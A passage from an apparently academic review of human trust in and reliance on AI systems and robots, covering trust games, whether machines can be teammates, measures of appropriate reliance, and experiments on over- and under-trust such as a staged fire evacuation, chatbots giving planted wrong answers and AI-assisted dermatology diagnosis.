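Whether the driver's choice matches the car's quality matters far more than either one alone. If *p* is the chance that the car would drive well, she should use autonomous mode when 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is greater than −50*p* + 30(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 57%.

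Razin and Feigh tested the approach with 60 people online, who each read eight scenarios and decided whether to trust a person or a machine. Statistical models that used measures from the theory predicted these decisions better than traditional strategies from game theory. They fitted decisions about machines about as well as decisions about people. One model matched every decision in the data, but a flexible model can do that by overfitting, and errors were considerably higher on new data.

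The similarity between people and machines is less surprising given that the scenarios assigned payoffs to the trusted partner in both cases. A real car does not suffer when its driver stops using it, but Razin and Feigh allow the car's payoffs to belong to its manufacturer, owner or insurer.

### Can a machine be a teammate?

People who call machines teammates usually point to how the work is organised. The person and the robot with the battery share a goal, and neither can finish safely unless the other does its part. People also respond to machines socially, for example by hiding their doubts from a robot that has taken their advice.

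Critics of the word "teammate", including Groom and Nass and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object that a machine has no stake in the result and can't bear the blame for it. A human teammate who fails may lose pay, a job or a friend's respect, which gives colleagues a reason to expect effort and honesty. Calling a machine a teammate suggests that the same reason applies, which encourages unwarranted trust.

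The public may agree more with the critics. *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust* cites a survey of 1,007 people in which 50% would accept information from a robot but only 16% would be willing to work in a team with one. In *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, researchers asked people about robots that store jackets in a theatre cloakroom. One person said the question was about trusting the theatre to provide good service and had nothing to do with trusting the robots. This person placed their trust in the theatre, which would be blamed if the service failed.

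A machine can have something like a stake in cooperating. The S++ algorithm changes its strategy when its earnings fall, so a partner can influence it through punishment. This gives the partner a reason to expect cooperation, even though S++ has no feelings about losing. In Makovi and colleagues' experiment, 42% of Punishers paid to punish a bot that had not shared, close to the 48% who punished a person. Punishing a bot can improve its behaviour only if its designers have programmed it to respond, and they could remove that response in the next update.

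The defenders are right that a robot can do part of a teammate's job without having a stake, for example by admitting a mistake. Suppose the robot scout reports, "I cleared the last building by mistake because my chemical sensor is clogged." The searcher now knows to wear her gear wherever there might be gas, and she can be somewhat reassured that the robot reports its faults.

Suppose a robot scout fails because of a clogged sensor and says only, "I'm sorry, I'll do better." The same words from a human scout would be some reason to trust him, because he has accepted blame he might have avoided and will look worse if he fails again. The robot risks neither blame nor its reputation, and its sensor is still clogged. Its promise is worth believing only if something connects the promise to its later behaviour, as with S#, whose proposals came from the strategy it was about to follow. The critics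 are right that someone who hears remorse in the apology will trust the robot too much.

"Teammate" is therefore a reasonable description of how the work is shared, but a poor reason for trust. Some of the cadets' robots admitted mistakes, but the analysis did not separate the effect of these admissions from that of the robots' other features. A better experiment would give two groups the same report of a clogged sensor and add an apology for only one. If the group that received the apology then entered more laboratories without protective gear than the other group, the apology would have increased their trust in the robot without justification.

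## How to tell appropriate reliance from mere agreement

Appropriate reliance means being able to tell when a machine is right and when it is wrong, and following it only when it is right. Someone can trust a machine highly, or agree with it nearly always, without being able to do that. For example, an apology from a robot might lead a searcher to follow it more often, but counting how often she follows it would not show whether she does so at the right times.

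Trust questionnaires predict even agreement only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of whether a person's decisions are good. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations and gets seven right. Suppose a person follows seven of the ten, so that she agrees with the AI 70% of the time. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are right. If she overrides three of the right ones and follows the three wrong ones, only four are right. If she chooses which seven to follow at random, she would get 5.8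 right on average.

### Calibration and discrimination

A user has well-calibrated trust if they believe an AI system is right 80% of the time and it is. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones in individual cases, and a user can be well calibrated without it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mention a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, where experienced photographers override it. A beginner could know exactly how often it fails without knowing that snow is the problem.

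The beginner knows only enough to choose between always using automatic exposure and never using it. Sometimes no one can do better. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones, which do. If all of a machine's errors are random, people should always follow it if it is more accurate on average than they are, and never follow it if it is less accurate. If some are systematic, people may be able to catch them and achieve *complementary performance*, getting more right than either the person or the machine would alone.

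Calibration and discrimination differ partly in their level of detail. A photographer who knows how often automatic exposure works in snow, and how often it works elsewhere, is calibrated for each kind of scene and can therefore tell many of the good exposures from the bad ones.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

People can agree with an AI system by coincidence, so Schemmer and colleagues ask them to answer alone, then show them the advice and let them answer again, as in the investment experiments. They borrowed this design from research on human advisers, and it is now the usual one.

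Even then, cases in which the first answer already matches the advice reveal nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out and calculate two scores from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person ended right.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held firm.

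Someone who perfectly distinguished the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always adopted the AI's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Schoeffer and colleagues have two reservations about asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice. In many real decisions, the advice is on the screen from the start, so nobody gives a first answer. People may also stick to an answer simply because they have already committed to it.

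### Two users who switch equally often

Suppose two users each judge the same 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with help from the same AI system. Before seeing its advice, both give the same answers:

| | Reviews | User A switches | User B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI both right | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
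| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **27** |

Alone, each user would get 70 right and the AI would get 80. After seeing the advice, User A gets 79 right (58 + 3 + 18) and User B gets 87 (58 + 7 + 22). Both switched 27 times, and both ended up agreeing with the AI on 93 reviews, so no count of switches or agreements can distinguish them. The two scores can:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 18 of 22 (82%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |
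| Relative self-reliance | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

User A's 82% is close to what she would have scored by guessing. Someone who switched in a random 27 of the 34 disagreements would average 79% on AI reliance and 21% on self-reliance, and end with about 78 right answers. User A's trust could still be perfectly calibrated, because she might know that the AI is right 80% of the time and switch in about 80% of disagreements, like the people in the chemical-plant experiment who matched their responses to the odds.

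A person who switches at random is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, so the two scores add up to 100% on average. User A's add up to 107% and User B's to 158%. The amount above 100% is a quick check on whether someone can tell when the AI is right or is only switching more or less often.

This check casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of their experiment. They had 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, and included equal numbers of right and wrong AI recommendations so there would be enough errors to study. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

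| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in the first group switched their answers in 28.1% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 29.6% when it was right. They mostly kept their first answers in both cases, so their high self-reliance score does not show that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way.

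The highlighted words raised AI reliance (p = 0.05) without significantly lowering self-reliance (p = 0.54), so people may have become slightly better at telling the cases apart. But the researchers tested each score separately, which doesn't establish that the sum of the two rose by more than chance. Each score also rests on only about four reviews per person.

Scores for AI reliance and self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but with lower self-reliance than no explanation. This could happen if people switched to the AI's answer more often without getting better at choosing when to switch.

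A single overall score would hide this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice didn't detectably depend on whether the advice was right. When an AI system is usually right, people can improve their overall score by following it more often, even if they don't recognise its mistakes. User A, for example, would get one more answer right by always following the system.

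### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

User A's results seem to support opposite conclusions. She did better than she would have alone but worse than the AI, which suggests she should have relied on it more. But when she and the AI disagreed, nine of her 13 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and only four from rejecting correct advice, which suggests she relied on it too much.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that contradictions like this arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people follow the AI with whether they choose the right cases. They separate the two with four quantities:

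- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer. It is 27 out of 34, or 79%, for both users.
- The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which is 80 right answers here.
- The *rational benchmark* is the average score of a perfectly rational user who has the same information and chooses between her own first answer and the AI's. She knows how likely each is to be right, given everything she can see, but she doesn't know the correct answer.
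- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score such a user could achieve if she had to switch exactly as often as the real one.

The total loss then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark

discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual score

The benchmark depends on what users can tell from the information they have. Suppose both users have stayed at the hotels in seven of the 34 disputed reviews, and they are always right when they disagree with the AI about a hotel they know. The AI is right about 22 of the other 27, but nothing in the reviews shows which. A rational user would keep her own answers for the seven hotels she knows and adopt the AI's for the rest. She would get 87 right (58 + 7 + 22). She would still get 13 wrong, five where she adopted the AI's wrong answer and eight where she and the AI were both wrong, but she could not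 have known which ones.

| | Switches | Right answers | Best score with that many switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 27 | 79 | 87 | 0 | 8 |
| User B | 27 | 87 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 34 | 80 | 80 | 7 | 0 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 70 | 70 | 17 | 0 |

User B does as well as a perfectly rational user. User A relies on the AI exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, so telling her to trust it more, or trust it less, would not fix the problem. She needs to notice when a review is about a hotel she knows.

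Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 7 here (87 − 80). The result is the share of the possible benefit from combining the person and the AI that the user has lost. User A's discrimination loss is 8/7, or 114%, so she loses the whole benefit and does slightly worse than the AI would alone.

Someone who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero because she never chooses between cases, so a zero is not always a sign of skill. The framework counts her whole loss as excessive reliance.

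Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments:

- In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational user would have gained little from adding human judgement. People therefore had little chance of beating the AI, however well they used it.
- Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI system about as accurate as they were. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further gain. The original researchers suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than a rational user would, but this cost them little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
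- Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The last result also matters for the design that asks people to answer both before and after seeing the advice. If giving a first answer changes how people rely on advice, the two scores may not apply to people who see the advice from the start.

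The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because researchers can't calculate how often the AI is right about cases of exactly the same kind. In their main reanalyses, Guo and colleagues treated the outcome of each case as if a rational user could have predicted it from the details. In the hotel example, this would raise the benchmark to 92 and assign both users a reliance loss of five answers, although neither could have avoided those mistakes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives an upper limit, and report that their conclusions also held with a lower estimate made by grouping similar cases.

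The framework also assumes that people adopt either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover an investor who moves partway towards a recommendation. It doesn't show why someone is bad at judging when to rely on the AI, either. User A, for example, may overestimate the AI's knowledge of those seven hotels or underestimate her own.

### Three views of the same answers

Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and selected 22 from 729 search results. They found three views:

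- The *traditional view*, in ten studies, compares the final decision with the advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand.
- The *appropriateness view*, also in ten studies, uses Schemmer and colleagues' two scores.
- The *dominance view*, in two studies, comes from Cabitza and colleagues and asks whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

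The 100 hotel reviews look different under each view:

| First answer, advice, final answer | User A | User B | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 58 | 58 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 3 | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 9 | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
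| Wrong, right, right | 18 | 22 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 4 | 0 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 8 | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, User A over-relied in 17 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and User B in 13. In eight of those cases, each user had already made the mistake before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether an AI system caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. This is a good reason to separate the cases, but leaving out the eight may go too far. A user who was about to reread a review might stop when the AI confirms her wrong answer, and neither score would record that.

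"Beneficial over-reliance" is a confusing name for correcting a mistake with the AI's help. A reader who saw only the word "over-reliance" in two papers could easily assume both measured the same behaviour.

The measures vary as much as the definitions. Accuracy was the most common, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13, relative AI reliance in ten and relative self-reliance in nine. Only eight studies measured under-reliance, so researchers have paid less attention to people who refuse good advice.

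Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly members of the public or online workers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The results may not apply to experts such as radiologists or pilots, who might spot a machine's errors more easily or be too confident to accept its corrections. Experts' reliance is also harder to measure this way. If an expert and an AI system are each right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, each score will be based on only about five cases in every hundred.

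Raees and Papangelis add that most studies measured one-off interactions, and that the measures assume people can accept or reject the advice and that the right answer is known. But text from a generative AI system may be only partly right, and may be useful to some readers but not others. Personal and moral advice is harder still to assess because it may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out. In such cases, researchers can observe whether a person changed her mind but can't use these measures to determine whether she should have.

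### When following wrong advice is reasonable

User B accepted wrong advice about five hotels he didn't know. The AI was right in 22 of 27 disagreements about hotels like those, so following it was the best policy available to him. Yet the five cases count as errors of reliance under all three views.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how the decision turned out, which they call *outcome-graded reliance*. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment failed. They also imagine an AI system giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this standard relying on the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

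They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than the person, and not otherwise. Luck then makes no difference to the verdict. It also stops excusing bad decisions that turn out well, such as refusing advice that is usually right and happening to be correct:

| Measure | Follows advice that is usually right but wrong this time | Refuses such advice and happens to be right |
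|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | Over-reliance | Appropriate |
| Two reliance scores | Lowers self-reliance | Raises self-reliance |
| Dominance view | Detrimental over-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Strategy-graded reliance | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Decision-theoretic framework | No expected loss | Expected loss |

The last row assumes a benchmark based on what the user could have known. The version of that benchmark that treats every outcome as predictable would also judge by results.

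Strategy-graded reliance is fairer to the user but harder to measure, because someone has to decide which information the expectation should be based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the AI's past record, the details of the case and the AI's explanation. If User B could have looked up each unfamiliar hotel in ten seconds and caught the AI's mistakes, following it without looking seems less reasonable. Outcome-graded scores avoid this problem because they need only the recorded answers. They also help identify harm, since a system that often leads people to abandon right answers does damage even if each person had good reason to believe it.

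The two approaches are compatible if researchers stop treating 100% as the target for the outcome scores. Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors make a perfect result impossible. A perfectly rational user with User B's information would get the same self-reliance score he did, 58%, even though it looks mediocre.

Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when. Both follow it only in those cases and otherwise answer for themselves, so Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, so the difference comes from their own ability.

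Appropriate reliance also depends on how serious each mistake would be. Fok and Weld describe the best strategy as relying on whoever is most likely to be right, which works only if all mistakes are equally bad. In the search of 1,000 buildings, for example, raising the penalty for a virtual death made it sensible to wear gear even after the robot's silence, although the robot was as accurate as before. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this because it measures losses in whatever the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A searcher who put on gear after every silence would seem to rely too little on the robot if we counted only right and wrong answers, but with the higher penalty, the framework would show no loss from her choice.

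## The evidence on over-trust and under-trust

In experiments, people have followed machines that were wrong and ignored machines that were right, sometimes within the same study. Researchers often describe these results as over-trust or under-trust, although most of the experiments recorded what people did, not what they thought of the machine.

### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which each participant followed a robot to a meeting room and later had to leave the building during a fake fire. According to an account by Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It took some participants straight to the room, but led others into the wrong room first and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke,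 which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the door they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it guide badly. The groups were small, though. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had guided them badly, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about 5% of the time.

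The researchers ran follow-up tests with 16 more people. In some, the robot broke down before the alarm and an experimenter told the participant that it had, but nearly everyone still followed it. In the last test, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Of six people, two tried to go in, two waited beside the robot and two left the way they had come. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that mistakes during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

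The setting may explain much of this. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers suggested that participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The robot's label also gave them a reason to expect that it could lead them to a fire exit, even if it had done badly at finding a meeting room.

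For the first 26 people, the robot's advice wasn't bad, because it pointed to an exit and away from a smoky hallway. Only the six who were sent towards the dark room had clearly wrong advice, and two of them rejected it. A comparison group that saw a lit arrow on a stand would help. If everyone followed the arrow too, we would learn more about emergencies and experiments than about robots. The staged fire is good evidence that seeing a machine make mistakes doesn't always stop people from following it, but weak evidence that they trusted it.

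### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Experiments with chatbots allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control whether each of the chatbot's answers is right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

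In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone on puzzles and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
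| Followed its answer after opening it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot were only slightly less likely to follow it when it was wrong than when it was right. They followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, but that figure overstates how often it misled them, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. People working without the chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong.

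The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. When the chatbot was wrong, having it available lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it made no difference on puzzles where they left the chat closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% where they opened it, which is about 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong chatbot answers they consulted. The same calculation gives 46 right answers gained per 100 when the chatbot was right.

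Shaw and Nave call the pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they apply the term to 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted a faulty answer. But the data don't establish that scrutiny was minimal. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered, as would someone who had already thought of 10 cents and saw it confirmed.

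Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow faulty answers. But they rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have influenced their ratings as well as the other way round.

The other two experiments changed the conditions:

- *A 30-second deadline* lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% with no deadline).
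- *Money and feedback* helped considerably. Participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%).

Because the same people received both money and feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. They could also see from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, which people seldom find out so quickly in other settings. Even so, they followed more than half of its wrong answers.

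These results don't show that people would do better without a chatbot in ordinary use. Based on the first experiment's figures, access would raise average accuracy if the chatbot were right more than 36% of the time and people behaved the same way. In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot at most once. With no deadline, they got 51.5% right, while more frequent users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of 50.2%. Using a chatbot that was right half the time therefore made little difference to average accuracy, but it made people's results depend largely on whether the chatbot was right.

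### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to AI changes people's willingness to decline to answer when they don't know. In total, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

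The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The questions asked about details that text on the internet rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In most of the experiments, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved earlier. In two experiments, some participants could ask for advice, and they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Another experiment used the same payments but showed the advice automatically.

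| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved wrong answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
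| 4: advice shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every condition. Without money at stake, it also cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the last three experiments, so some people must have abandoned answers they knew or could have guessed. Average confidence, which only experiment 2 measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

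Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3) and got more answers right when they had access to AI. Money also made people with AI more willing to decline in experiments 3 and 4, but they still declined far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

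The table implies that people with AI lost more money in experiment 3 than people without it. Those without AI who had money at stake got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, an average loss of half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of 6 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and AI raises people's confidence above it. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is over 50%. Someone who is 73.5% confident should therefore answer, and her mistake is being so confident. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing how often people with and without AI decline to answer at the same level of confidence.

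It is harder to say whether the confidence was unreasonable. Participants saw no warning that the questions were unusually hard for AI, and someone whose chatbot is generally reliable has some reason to believe its answers.

The experiments show how badly access to AI can affect people when it gives wrong answers without warning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. Someone using one of these models might therefore say "I don't know" less often and still get more answers right. Nobody has yet tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

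### Doctors

Results from film trivia are weak evidence of how experts make decisions in their own field. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But clinicians working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Overall accuracy can't show whether they followed its mistakes or rejected its correct answers.

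Researchers can test over-reliance more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised study with written cases, also summarised in *AI Consilium*. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both over-trust and under-trust. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with citations to medical sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement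 may have come from thinking about the question again.

Whether the doctors followed CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor ended up right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on citations was generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors who rated it found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

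Doctors failed to benefit from CORA's correct answer in 61 cases and gave up a correct answer for its wrong one in 17, although Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of the second error. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points better than the doctors who used it. The 17 cases may still matter more in a clinic, because using AI would give a patient the wrong treatment instead of the right one.

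The researchers didn't assign citation support at random, so it may not have caused the doctors' decisions. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately. An experiment that attached good or irrelevant sources to the same answers could test whether citation support affects doctors' decisions.

### Aversion and appreciation

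People outside medicine also reject good advice. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

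In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. When people estimated quantities or forecast how popular songs would be, they gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

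People can also give current language models too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI system's response and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but the researchers estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, people followed the AI in about 70% of disagreements. A rule that used their stated confidence and the AI's record on each question would have followed it in 92% and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

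People can give the AI about a quarter of the proper weight and still follow it 70% of the time because the weight applies to *log-odds*. These are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Log-odds from independent pieces of evidence can be added. Suppose an AI system that is right 95% of the time disagrees with you on a question with two possible answers. The log-odds that it is right are 2.94. Multiplying by a weight of 0.285 gives 0.84, which corresponds to a confidence of 70%. You would therefore switch whenever you were less than 70% sure of your own answer, which may be most of the time. If you gave the AI full weight, you would switch unless you were more than 95% sure.

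The estimate of 28.5% may overstate how much people under-trust AI. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by running each model up to 50 times on the same question and counting how often it was right. Participants saw a single conversation and could not know this figure, so some of the apparent under-trust may be reasonable uncertainty about how good the AI was on that question. Participants could also read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not take into account. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants.

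Some of the underweighting reflects how people treat advice from anyone, so someone who discounts a chatbot's advice may also discount a colleague's. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate.

### What decides which error appears

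The AI's accuracy partly determines which error researchers can find. If the AI is always wrong, as in the film experiments, people can only rely on it too much, and if it is always right, they can only rely on it too little. The ChatBench participants who followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements were relying on it too little, but the same rate would be far too high for Step 3.5 Flash on film trivia. Two experiments may therefore reach opposite conclusions even when people behave in much the same way in both.

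The alternative to following the machine probably explains some of the remaining differences in behaviour. In the staged fire, the alternative was to walk through smoke. In the film experiments, it was a dim memory or no answer. Dietvorst's participants could choose a human forecaster, and the ChatBench participants had already written down their own answers, which they may have been reluctant to give up.

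Seeing a machine make errors also affects trust, but the effect seems to depend on whether people can check its next answer. Dietvorst's participants could not tell which of the model's future forecasts would be wrong, so once they lost confidence in it, they could only avoid it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who learned that the chatbot made mistakes could work through the puzzle again, and they rejected more of its wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in many other ways and Shaw and Nave's also paid people for accuracy.

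Expertise seems to make people more likely to reject advice. Logg's professional forecasters showed this tendency, as did the doctors in the dermatology study who rejected most of CORA's correct answers when the citations didn't seem to support them. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about language models often came from the lack of visible evidence for the models' conclusions. Some of this caution is justified, because an expert's own judgement is a better alternative to the advice than a novice's.

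### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation researchers distinguish two failures. *Complacency* is failing to monitor a machine, usually because it has been reliable and the person is busy. *Automation bias* is giving the machine's output too much weight in a decision, even when there is evidence against it. A searcher who never looks at a robot's camera feed is complacent. One who smells gas but goes in without gear because the robot recommended it shows automation bias.

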